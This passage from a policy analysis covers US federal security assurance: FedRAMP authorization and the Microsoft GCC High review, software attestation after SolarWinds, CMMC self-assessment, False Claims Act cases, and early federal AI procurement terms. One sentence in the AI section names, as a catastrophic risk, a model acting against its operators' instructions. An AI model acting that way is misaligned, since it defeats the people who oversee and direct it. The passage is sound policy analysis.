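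The controls come from NIST's general catalogue and include several of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles. From the moderate level up, users and programs may have only the access they need for their tasks (least privilege), and network boundaries must block all traffic that no rule explicitly allows (fail-safe defaults). At every level, the system must enforce its access rules, which is a loose version of complete mediation.

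The catalogue also contains a control called "reference monitor", the small, tamper-resistant mechanism that the Air Force's advisers proposed in 1972, but NIST does not include it in any of its standard baselines. The baselines, like class C2, therefore do not require economy of mechanism, and a vendor can meet them with a large, complicated system.

Most services have reached authorization through an agency sponsor, in roughly these steps:

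1. The vendor writes a security plan that explains how the service meets each control.
2. A third-party assessor, which the vendor hires and pays, tests the service and reports the results. The vendor then lists the remaining weaknesses and says when it will fix them.
3. The sponsoring agency reviews these documents, decides whether it can accept the risk, and authorizes the service for its own use.
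4. FedRAMP's office reviews the package and lists the service as authorized in its online Marketplace.
5. Other agencies use the same package to issue their own authorizations.
6. The vendor keeps sending its customers security reports, such as the results of vulnerability scans. This is continuous monitoring.

Cloud providers could also seek authorization through a board of the chief information officers of GSA and the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, but the board could take on only a few services at a time.

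Under the 2022 law, an agency must presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate for its own use. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), a memo from OMB's director to all agencies, described two exceptions: an agency can ask for more if it has a "demonstrable need" or if the existing package is substantially deficient. Because of the presumption, a mistake in the first review can spread to every agency that relies on it.

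The sponsor route also lets an agency choose and start using a service before FedRAMP finishes its review. The Department of Veterans Affairs still buys in this order. Edwards (2026) reported in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* that the department clarified in July that a vendor can win a cloud contract without certification. This keeps competition open, since few vendors would pay for a review without a likely customer, but it makes it harder for FedRAMP to reject a service.

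### Why vendors built government editions

Most cloud companies had designed their services for private customers. Of the 11 vendors that answered GAO's questionnaire, eight said that the changes FedRAMP required were expensive and slow. Several had to re-engineer their infrastructure. Two had to change their encryption to comply with FIPS 140-3, a requirement that now exposes cloud vendors to the backlog in module testing. Four had to run functions such as vulnerability management twice, once for commercial customers and once in the environment they kept for agencies.

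Updates gave vendors another reason to keep their government and commercial editions separate. Under the old rules, a vendor needed approval before it made a significant change to an authorized service. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, put the wait at four to 12 months in 2023. A vendor with a single edition would have had to hold back new features from its private customers during that wait.

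FedRAMP (2025) concluded that its own requirements had "effectively forced" companies to build government editions that were worse and more expensive than the commercial ones. Nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a government edition. FedRAMP was promoting its reforms at the time, which gave it a reason to criticize the old system, but vendors' statements to GAO support its conclusion.

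Private customers did not automatically get the new protection when vendors built it into separate government editions. Young's memo told FedRAMP to stop encouraging such editions, partly so that vendors would build security improvements into the services everybody uses. It also gave GSA a year to plan how agencies could move away from government-only infrastructure.

### Use, exceptions and cost

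Agencies did reuse reviews. GAO counted 390 FedRAMP authorizations at 24 major agencies in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023, about 60% more than in 2019. FedRAMP had authorized 300 services by then, so each had about five agency authorizations on average.

Not every agency complied. Nine told OMB that they were using unauthorized cloud services in the last quarter of 2022, including GSA, which runs FedRAMP. Fourteen reported using only authorized services, and the Defense Department reported separately. The true number of agencies using unauthorized services may have been higher, because the Departments of Veterans Affairs and the Treasury told GAO that they had used them, and neither was among the nine. Their officials said that some services met special needs and that others were in use before FedRAMP existed. GAO had recommended in 2019 that OMB monitor compliance, but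 by January 2024 OMB had not fully done so.

Eight vendors' estimates of what an authorization cost them ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million, but the vendors counted different expenses. One vendor's $367,000 covered only the assessor's fee, while a small business's $3 million also included staff, contractors and infrastructure changes. Sponsoring agencies' estimates ranged from $12,000 to $706,000.

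At a 40% profit margin, a vendor would need $750,000 in federal sales to recover the lowest of these costs and $9.25 million to recover the highest. A large company can expect sales on that scale, but many small ones cannot. In GAO's *Cloud Computing* (2026), officials at 15 of 24 agencies reported trouble finding authorized services. Eleven of those agencies had abandoned or seriously delayed purchases because a vendor could not or would not go through FedRAMP. The Department of Housing and Urban Development lost an authorized vendor during a purchase because the vendor decided that keeping its authorization cost more than it brought in.

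According to GAO, less than 1% of the cloud services on the commercial market were authorized. Agencies would have no use for many of the others, so the figure exaggerates the shortage. But it suggests that most cloud companies either never considered selling to the government or decided that the business was not worth the cost of compliance.

### Monitoring after authorization

Unlike a C2 rating or a FIPS 140 certificate, continuous monitoring can keep up with changes to a product, but only if somebody reads the reports. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies, one a platform for building software and the other a finished application. The agencies could show full monitoring for three of the eight:

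| Agency and system | Carried out a monitoring plan | Reviewed the vendor's reports | Used vulnerability tools | Reviewed audit logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State, platform | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| State, application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transportation, platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transportation, application | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Veterans Affairs, platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
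| Veterans Affairs, application | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Small Business Administration, platform | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Small Business Administration, application | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A "no" means the agency did not give GAO adequate evidence, so agencies may have done some of the work without recording it. The sample is also too small to represent the whole government, but GAO had found similar gaps at four other agencies in 2023. Audit logs were one of C2's main features, and for three of these eight systems, agencies could not show that they had read the logs.

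Three of the eight agreements with vendors also did not fully define how the agency would measure the vendor's performance or what would happen if the vendor fell short. Under such an agreement, an agency may find it hard to make the vendor fix problems found through monitoring.

### The GCC High case

Government Community Cloud High, or GCC High, is a government edition of Microsoft's Office 365 for highly sensitive data. ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of it from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

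In early 2020, Melinda Rogers, then the Justice Department's deputy chief information officer, approved GCC High and soon deployed it across the department. A third-party assessor had examined the product, and Justice had done its own evaluation. FedRAMP listed GCC High in its Marketplace as "in process", which was good publicity, and received its package for final review in April. GAO had recently found that some agency reviews were poor and that FedRAMP had approved incomplete packages, so FedRAMP's staff were reading new ones more carefully.

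The reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved through each service in GCC High and where the system encrypted and decrypted it. An email may pass through many servers. If one server decrypts it and sends it on unprotected, an intruder at that point can read it, however good the encryption is elsewhere. A reviewer has to see every step of the route to rule this out.

Microsoft said the request was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with its email service, Exchange Online. After some months, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where encryption began and ended. Similar exchanges went on for three years, and one former reviewer said the team never got past Exchange.

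John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with the government on the review, blamed FedRAMP, saying the company could not satisfy the reviewers "because there was no standard" for the diagrams. A spokesperson added that cloud providers had to guess how much detail FedRAMP wanted. The complaint is reasonable, and vendors had made much the same one about the Orange Book's demand for design documents.

But it does not fully explain the delay. FedRAMP gave Microsoft a template showing the level of detail it expected, and members of the FedRAMP team said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said Microsoft's own engineers had struggled to map its products, which were built on decades-old code. If they are right, the delay was partly due to a design too complicated for anyone to describe, which the principle of economy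 of mechanism is meant to prevent.

### What the assessors said in private

Microsoft used two assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms told the program privately in 2020 that they could not get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Kratos nevertheless recommended the product in its official assessment. Kratos says it would never approve a product it could not fully examine and that Microsoft submitted all the diagrams FedRAMP required. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions, and Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings.

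FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to speak to it confidentially because they might not want to criticize a paying client in an official report. These conversations sometimes revealed problems. But other agencies rely on the official report, so they would not have learned what an assessor told FedRAMP in private.

GSA told ProPublica that payment by vendors "does not create an inherent conflict of interest" for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should put problems in their formal findings. The private channel is evidence against the first claim, because FedRAMP would have had little need for it if assessors felt free to write down everything they found.

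FedRAMP could discipline assessors because it controlled their accreditation. It thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and placed Kratos on a corrective action plan, which could have led to the firm losing its accreditation. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training.

Anderson's warning about vendors who shop for lenient examiners seems to apply more strongly to FedRAMP than to FIPS 140, because FedRAMP assessors have more room for judgment than cryptographic laboratories do. Two vendors told GAO that assessors interpreted the requirements inconsistently, and one said the interpretation could greatly change its costs. Another vendor complained that it was hard to find an assessor that suited its priorities and budget. Vendors therefore had a reason and an opportunity to choose lenient assessors, though none of this proves that they did.

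### From the end of talks to authorization

In the summer of 2023, Chinese state hackers stole email from senior U.S. officials through GCC, a cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud that FedRAMP had authorized. The White House's chief information security officer asked FedRAMP for a briefing. Afterward, Brian Conrad, the program's interim director, believed the White House would support him if he held Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else.

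In October 2023, Conrad ended the review of GCC High. He wrote to Microsoft that his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with the company, but still did not have the diagrams. Microsoft would have to start again if it wanted an authorization.

Microsoft asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat with Bergin across the table from Conrad and criticized FedRAMP's work. Bergin argued that FedRAMP should accept what Justice and the assessor had already found. He later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP distrusted an assessor it had approved, it should have raised this with the assessor. Rogers joined Microsoft in 2025. The company says her hiring was unrelated to the review.

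FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, reopened the case in the summer of 2024 with a different team. The team set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence, and it reviewed only two of the product's many services, Exchange Online and Teams. It found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how quickly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Microsoft says it never received this feedback.

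FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that a refusal "would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H". The authorization came with a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks and with conditions for further oversight, which Microsoft says it has met.

One such risk became public in 2025, when Justice officials learned from ProPublica's reporting that engineers in China had been helping to maintain the department's cloud systems. The department's rules allowed only U.S. citizens to do this work without a waiver. The security plan that Microsoft gave the department did not mention foreign engineers. Microsoft, which has since ended the practice, says it told Justice officials about the engineers before 2020.

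### How use during the review removed the power to refuse

If FedRAMP had refused to authorize GCC High in April 2020, the decision would have inconvenienced mainly the Justice Department. Over the next four years, other agencies adopted the product, taking Justice's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. Defense contractors such as Boeing adopted it too. The Pentagon required its contractors' cloud services to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft sold GCC High as meeting them. By late 2024, a refusal could have forced all these customers to either move their email and files or keep using a product that the government had rejected.

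The same growth reduced Microsoft's reason to cooperate, since it kept its existing customers and gained new ones throughout the review. Suppose a product earns $50 million a year from agencies. If the vendor sees a 50% chance of refusal, its expected loss is $25 million a year, and even very expensive documents are worth supplying. If the product becomes so widespread that the chance drops to 5%, the expected loss is only $2.5 million a year.

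The officials who had approved GCC High also came to depend on FedRAMP's decision. Without FedRAMP's authorization, Rogers would have been responsible if hackers had broken into the product. Her department also had a better argument for authorization, because it considered the cloud an improvement on its old data centers. Agencies forced off GCC High might have ended up with something less secure.

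For these reasons, authorization with a warning may have been the least bad choice left in December 2024. The more serious mistake was letting the review continue for years without a deadline while the number of customers grew. If FedRAMP had been able to stop more agencies from adopting the product until Microsoft supplied the diagrams, refusing authorization would have remained practical, and Microsoft would have had a reason to supply them sooner.

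### How the reviews became faster

In October 2024, at the start of fiscal 2025, a final FedRAMP authorization was taking more than a year. Nearly 90 services were waiting, and FedRAMP planned to complete only 50 that fiscal year. Temporary funding had also run out.

In July 2025, GSA announced that FedRAMP had completed 114 authorizations so far that fiscal year, more than double the number for all of fiscal 2024. GSA said that an authorization now took about five weeks. By the end of September the total had reached 144, and FedRAMP said it had eliminated the backlog.

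GSA credited FedRAMP 20x, a reform it had announced in March 2025. But only four services had received authorization through 20x by the time of the July announcement, and FedRAMP counted 13 of the year's 144 authorizations under it. The rest used the old route, known as Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalogue.

Most of the increase therefore came from changes FedRAMP made in December 2024, the month it authorized GCC High. It moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its governing board also helped speed up final reviews by making them easier: reviewers could focus on whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk, instead of trying to remove every risk.

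### Automated evidence

The 20x reform changes the evidence that vendors provide. Under Rev5, a vendor writes long descriptions of its controls, which can be out of date soon after the assessor reads them. Under 20x, the vendor reports on a set of "Key Security Indicators", using data that its systems produce continuously and that software can check. For example, instead of writing a paragraph saying that it encrypts all stored files, a vendor could supply a daily record of whether each storage area is encrypted. GSA wants software to be able to check at least 80% of the requirements.

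The first pilot was for low-impact services. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, companies submitted 26 complete packages between May and August 2025, and the staff had time to review only 13. FedRAMP had granted 13 pilot authorizations by the end of September, so it seems to have turned down few if any of the services it reviewed. That could mean the reviews were lenient, or that only well-prepared companies volunteered.

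Automated evidence works well for checking features, much as known-answer tests work well for checking encryption algorithms. It can also reveal within hours that somebody has switched off a control, which an annual assessment would miss. But it covers only the parts of the system that the vendor has connected to it. If a company does not know all the routes its data takes, as seems to have been true of GCC High, the automated record will probably omit the unknown routes.

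To make updates easier, FedRAMP also lets vendors notify agencies of significant changes instead of waiting for permission. This removes one reason for a separate government edition and lets vendors fix flaws sooner. In line with Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, a 2025 proposal would have vendors ship their services with secure settings already in place and give agencies tools to check and restore those settings.

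### The charge of rubber-stamping

The program made these changes with fewer people. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, reduced FedRAMP's staff and budget early in 2025. ProPublica put the budget at $10 million a year, the lowest in a decade, and the remaining staff at roughly two dozen. People who have worked for the program told ProPublica that it is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry.

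GSA replies that the program has stronger oversight than it did when GCC High arrived in 2020. It also says FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves. Young's memo had described a more demanding role, in which FedRAMP "must be an expert program" able to validate vendors' security claims. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who helped write the memo, thinks the public expects the program to do that.

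The law partly supports GSA, since agency heads remain responsible for the security of their own systems. GSA's figures also show progress on delay, which was a real complaint. Packages spent much of that time waiting, and cutting the wait does not by itself make a review worse.

But the narrower role depends on agencies examining the packages themselves, and many lack the staff. Officials at five of the six agencies GAO questioned for its 2024 report said they were short of money, people or time, even for services they had chosen to sponsor. The presumption of adequacy also discourages agencies from doing their own reviews. In draft rules from May 2026, FedRAMP told agencies not to add security requirements of their own unless the agency head or a delegate found a demonstrable need. If FedRAMP leaves the judgment to agencies and agencies rely on FedRAMP, the assessor paid by the vendor may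 be the only outsider who has examined the service closely. The government can still prosecute vendors who lie about their security, but only after they have done so.

Neither side has shown whether authorized services have become more or less secure. GSA's figures measure speed and volume. The critics' strongest example, GCC High, went through the old process, with a long review and a larger staff, and FedRAMP still approved it. NIST reported how many flaws its laboratories found in cryptographic modules before certifying them. FedRAMP does not appear to have published a similar count, which would be a better measure of its reviews than the number of authorizations.

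### The 2026 rules and the first results

FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced on 25 June that 20x was open to any cloud provider. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 now cover both 20x and Rev5, and use the term "certification" for an authorization. They become mandatory for everyone on 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027, and *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, expects Rev5 status to end altogether by the end of 2028.

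Under the new rules, vendors largely choose their own security methods and must justify them. They can therefore get credit for protections outside a fixed list, which the Orange Book did not allow. Evaluating their justifications takes more expert judgment, at a time when FedRAMP has fewer staff. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that vendors must also report on their certified services every quarter. According to FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules*, existing providers that do not adapt will lose their certification.

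Four classes replace the old levels. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, gives the number of 20x certifications in early November:

| Class | Closest old level | Certified under the 2026 rules | Certified in the pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | 7 | None |
| B | Low | None | 12 |
| C | Moderate | 1 | About 14 |
| D | High | None | None |

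Perplexity, an AI search company, received the only full Class C certification, and GSA and the Department of Agriculture can now use its service. OpenAI's ChatGPT has a Class C certification from the pilot, and Google's Gemini for Government has a Class B certification. Nearly 100 other products, including some from Anthropic, had begun the process.

These numbers are small compared with the 131 Rev5 authorizations of fiscal 2025, but the Class B and C routes had opened only on 31 August. FedRAMP says agencies already use the pilot products widely but admits it lacks the data to show this. Nobody has yet tried 20x on a high-impact service such as GCC High, because the Class D pilot had produced no certifications by November.

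## 2021–2026: Signed statements from software suppliers and defense contractors

The Orange Book, FIPS 140 and FedRAMP all relied on outside examiners to check products. Outside review is too slow and expensive for all the ordinary software that agencies use. After 2021, the government instead asked suppliers for an attestation, a signed statement that they follow stated security practices.

The government began requiring signed statements from software suppliers because of an intrusion at SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many agencies used to manage their networks. Hackers working for Russian intelligence got into the company's build system, the computers that turn source code into a finished program, and hid a backdoor in Orion updates. SolarWinds digitally signed the updates and sent them out in the spring of 2020. About 18,000 customers installed one, and the hackers then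 broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Reading Orion's source code would not have revealed the problem, because the hackers altered the program only during the build.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Executive Order to Overhaul Software Supply Chain* describes it as a direct response to SolarWinds and similar incidents. The order, *Improving the Nation’s Cybersecurity* (2021), stated that commercial software often lacked transparency, enough attention to resisting attack, and adequate controls against tampering. It required NIST to identify better practices, which NIST published in *Software Supply Chain Security Guidance Under Executive Order (EO) 14028 Section 4e* (2022). In September 2022, OMB memorandum M-22-18 required agencies to use only software whose producers attested to following those practices.

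### What suppliers signed

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the final form in March 2024. The supplier made four statements:

- It developed and built the software in secure environments. For example, it kept its build systems separate, required more than a password to log in, and monitored who had access.
- It made a good-faith effort to keep its source code supply chain trustworthy, including code from other companies.
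- It kept records of where its code and components came from, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checked for vulnerabilities before each release, had a process for dealing with them, and accepted reports from outsiders.

The first statement addressed the weakness that the SolarWinds hackers had used. But all four statements described how the company worked, and a company could follow every practice and still ship a badly designed product. The form did not require the product itself to follow least privilege or have a small, simple design.

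The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, had to sign the form. A supplier that could not vouch for a practice could explain what it did instead and submit a plan to fix the gap, and the agency could then ask OMB for more time. Suppliers could also submit an assessment by a FedRAMP-approved assessor, but the process relied mostly on the signature. The form did not require test results or other evidence, although an agency could ask for more.

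Agencies were supposed to collect suppliers' signed forms for critical software by June 2024 and for other covered software by September. There appears to be no public count of how many suppliers signed. In *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form*, Mistry (2024) judged the early response weak. He worked for Lineaje, which sells software supply chain security products, so he had a commercial interest in the subject.

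### How the requirement ended

Four days before leaving office in January 2025, Biden signed a second order, the *Executive Order on Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation’s Cybersecurity*. It would have put the attestation into the government's purchasing regulation and required suppliers to send supporting evidence. CISA would have checked a sample of the statements against that evidence, and officials could have referred failures to the Justice Department. Anchore, a software security company, highlighted the order's stated reason, which was that some suppliers had promised to follow security practices but left well-known flaws unfixed.

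President Trump removed these provisions in June 2025. The 2022 mandate stayed in force, but Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in industry took the change as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

OMB withdrew the mandate on 23 January 2026 in memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought, OMB's director, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He also argued that it had kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may continue to use the form and may require suppliers to provide a list of a program's components on request.

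Vought was right that the process was unproven, since nobody had published evidence that it made software safer. The sample checks might have provided some, but the administration had cancelled them seven months earlier. He was also right that the form did not cover hardware, though OMB could have added a hardware requirement and kept the software one.

Another objection is that each agency can now ask for something different. A supplier with twenty agency customers could face twenty sets of terms, a duplication much like the one that led OMB to create FedRAMP. An agency with few security staff may ask for nothing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026) describes the memo as a move away from a standardized, government-wide approach.

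### Defense contractors grade themselves

The Defense Department (now also calling itself the Department of War) had relied on contractors' own statements for longer. Its rules cover contractors' own computers rather than the products they sell. Since 2016, the department has required companies that hold controlled unclassified information (sensitive material that is not secret) to meet 110 NIST security requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

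From late 2020, these companies also had to report a score to the department. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it fails, and the lowest possible score is −203. It loses five points if employees can log in with only a password, and three if it encrypts its files with a module that lacks FIPS 140 validation. A company with only those two failures scores 102. In most cases, nobody from outside the company checked its answers or its arithmetic.

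There is good evidence that such answers were unreliable. In 2019, the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements, including basic ones such as strong passwords. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021, but in July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that the true figure was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It later paid $4.6 million to settle the matter.

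A single case cannot show how common such errors are, and much of the other evidence comes from interested parties. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, August 2026) reported that contractors doubted their own scores even as those scores reached a record high. *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) described similar results from two surveys. Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which ran the surveys, both sell compliance products or services to contractors. But the Inspector General, who has no commercial interest, reached much the same conclusion.

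### The plan for outside assessment

The department's answer was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, which it set up in 2020 and simplified after contractors complained. CMMC mostly kept the existing requirements but added proof that a company met them. The department planned to introduce it in phases:

| Level | Information the company holds | Requirements | Who assesses | Planned start |
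|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The company, every year | November 2025 |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The company, every three years | November 2025 |
| 2, certified | Defense-related controlled information | 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years | November 2026 |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | A Defense Department center, every three years | November 2027 |

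Companies at every level also had to affirm each year that they still complied. MITRE (2024), which had been through many government assessments, called independent, in-person audits "a fundamental necessity". Level 2 raised the same concern as FedRAMP, because vendors paid the private firms that assessed them, but even a paid assessor would probably have noticed a gap of 246 points.

The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. PreVeil, a company that sells compliance software, put an outside assessment at $30,000 to $50,000. At that price, the roughly 80,000 companies it counted would pay a total of $2.4 billion to $4 billion for each three-year round.

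In July 2026, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave a much higher figure. She said the later phases could cost small and medium-sized businesses more than $7 billion a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Divided among about 100,000 companies, that is about $70,000 each per year. The department's highest estimate for an assessment is about $39,000 a year when spread over three years. The $7 billion therefore probably includes much of the cost of the security measures, which contracts had required for a decade. A company that had been reporting its compliance truthfully should already have paid for most of them.

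Davies had a better argument about capacity, saying that more than 100,000 companies needed outside assessments and only about 100 firms could perform them. To finish in three years, each firm would have had to complete about 333 assessments a year. GAO counted 633 certified assessors in December 2025, so each would have had to finish about one a week working alone. The requirement would have entered contracts gradually, so the whole industry did not have to pass by November 2026. Still, GAO had warned in March that the department had no plan for a shortage of assessors beyond granting waivers, which could defeat the program's purpose if used often.

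### The suspension

On 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended the second phase of CMMC, four months before it was due to start. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cited high costs and bureaucracy and said that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defense work. According to Byte Back (2026), a companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from tenders and existing contracts. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and assess themselves, and the government will assess a selected few.

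A task force had 60 days to recommend reforms. The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses came largely from the companies that would have had to pay. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sold the government more than $170 billion of goods and services in fiscal 2025, also backed the pause.

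In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, opposed any loosening of the standard. Matthew Travis, who runs the body that accredits the assessment firms, also opposed it, arguing in *The Cyber AB's Response to the DoW's Reforming CMMC* that the department had already tried self-assessment without success. His organization depends on outside assessment for its work, but the 2019 findings support his argument.

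PreVeil proposed a compromise in which small companies would assess themselves but have to keep evidence that the government could audit, while large ones would still need certification. This would ease the shortage of assessors, but it would work only if the government audited often enough for companies to expect an audit.

In October, the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The second phase was still suspended on 10 November, its original start date. Carahsoft's conference report from the next day, *The Top 5 Insights from CS5 East 2026*, treats the reforms as unfinished. As of early December 2026, therefore, only the self-assessment phase is in force.

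MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey by Redspin, a firm that performs CMMC assessments, in which most respondents either had the Level 2 certificate or were still working toward it. Those still working toward it may want to be ready if the requirement returns, or their larger customers may expect a certificate.

### The False Claims Act

Suppliers' signed statements get few outside checks, so the government depends on punishing suppliers who lie. Its main tool is the False Claims Act, a Civil War law against cheating the government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company cannot escape liability by choosing not to find out. Anyone with inside knowledge can file a suit on the government's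 behalf and usually receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered.

The Justice Department began systematically applying the law to cybersecurity promises in October 2021. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* points out that the suspension does not reduce this risk and may increase it, because self-assessment is now the main form of verification.

Most of these cases concern a contractor's own network. The settlement with Illumina, which the Justice Department announced in July 2025, is unusual because it concerned the design of a product. Illumina makes machines that read DNA, and federal agencies bought them with the software that runs them. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 the company:

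1. knowingly left security out of the software's design, development and installation, and did not monitor it adequately after sale;
2. gave too little support to the staff and systems responsible for product security;
3. failed to correct design features that created vulnerabilities;
4. falsely told customers that the software met security standards, including NIST's.

The government's theory was that agencies had paid for secure software and had not received it, so it did not need to show that anybody had broken into a machine. Illumina paid $9.8 million, of which $4.3 million was restitution. A former Illumina manager who had overseen products already on sale had brought the suit and received $1.9 million. The company did not admit liability, and no court ruled on the allegations.

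Individuals can also face criminal charges. In December 2025, a federal grand jury indicted a former Accenture employee for fraud and obstruction over a cloud platform that the company sold to agencies. Prosecutors allege that in 2020 and 2021 she falsely claimed that the platform met federal security requirements, and that she hid its shortcomings from outside assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. Accenture has said that it reported the matter to the government.

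### Whether liability changes design

A supplier can avoid liability for a false statement by improving the product or by promising less, and promising less is usually cheaper. The attestation form made it easy to promise less. For example, it would be hard to prove in court that a company had not kept records "to the greatest extent feasible". The contractors' score leaves less room for careful wording, because a company either requires a second proof of identity at login or does not. But before CMMC, the department set no general minimum score for winning a contract. The False Claims Act therefore gave companies a reason to report their scores truthfully, but little reason to improve a terrible one.

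Illumina's case comes closest to liability for bad design, but it is hard to tell whether the lawsuit changed the product. In April 2023, CISA and the Food and Drug Administration warned about flaws in Illumina's software. One flaw, which gave the software more privileges than it needed, could let an attacker take control of the machine. Illumina had a patch ready by then, more than two years before the settlement. The settlement does not identify particular flaws, so this one may not have been part of the dispute.

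The payment was also small for Illumina, at roughly 0.2% of a year's revenue. The hypothetical vendor described at the start could meet a security requirement with a $7 million retrofit. If it expects a one-in-five chance of a $9.8 million settlement, ignoring the requirement costs it about $2 million on average, which is less than the retrofit. It would do the retrofit if agencies otherwise refused to buy the product, because losing those sales would cost it $20 million a year in profit.

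The government can also weaken its own case by continuing to pay for a product after learning that it falls short. Under a 2016 Supreme Court decision, a false statement can create liability only if it was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. The supplier can cite the continued payments to argue that security was never a real condition of the sale.

The law's most useful feature may be the reward for insiders. Employees can see how much effort a vendor puts into security, which buyers can't, and a product manager who could receive a share of the settlement serves as an examiner the vendor didn't choose. But an insider can only report a broken promise. The mandatory form set a minimum that every supplier had to promise, and since January 2026 each agency has had to decide for itself whether to require such a promise.

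## 2025–2026: What federal contracts ask of AI suppliers

OMB added new terms for artificial intelligence while it was withdrawing its standard terms for ordinary software. The new terms mainly cover who owns the government's data, how easily an agency can change suppliers, and whether a model's answers are politically neutral. They contain very little about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting against its operators' instructions.

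### The policies behind the terms

OMB's main memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22 of April 2025, covers contracts from solicitations issued since October 2025. Agencies must stop suppliers from training commercial models on nonpublic government data without consent. They must also favor AI developed in the United States and seek terms that make it easier to leave a supplier, such as a right to export their data.

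A companion memorandum, M-25-21, governs how agencies use the systems they buy. If a system's output is the main basis for a decision that seriously affects people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its likely impact and provide human oversight. These duties would apply to a system that recommends who loses a disability benefit. They depend on how an agency uses a model, so an agency that bought one to summarize letters would face no extra requirement even if the model could also explain how to culture a dangerous virus.

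In July 2025, President Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that is a procurement mandate in the strict sense. Agencies may buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots, only if it follows two "unbiased AI principles", truthfulness and ideological neutrality. The order also requires agencies' contracts to charge the supplier for removing a model that breaks these principles.

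In December 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-26-04 on how to apply the order. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the guidance imposed documentation and disclosure duties on suppliers and required agencies to revise their purchasing policies. Agencies can request documents such as a system card, in which a developer describes a model and how it was tested. Some cards cover tests for dangerous capabilities, so a buyer may learn something about severe risks. The guidance doesn't require a model to achieve a particular result on these tests.

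### The Pentagon demands "any lawful use"

In July 2025, the Defense Department gave Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two prohibitions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion, quotes them as bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans".

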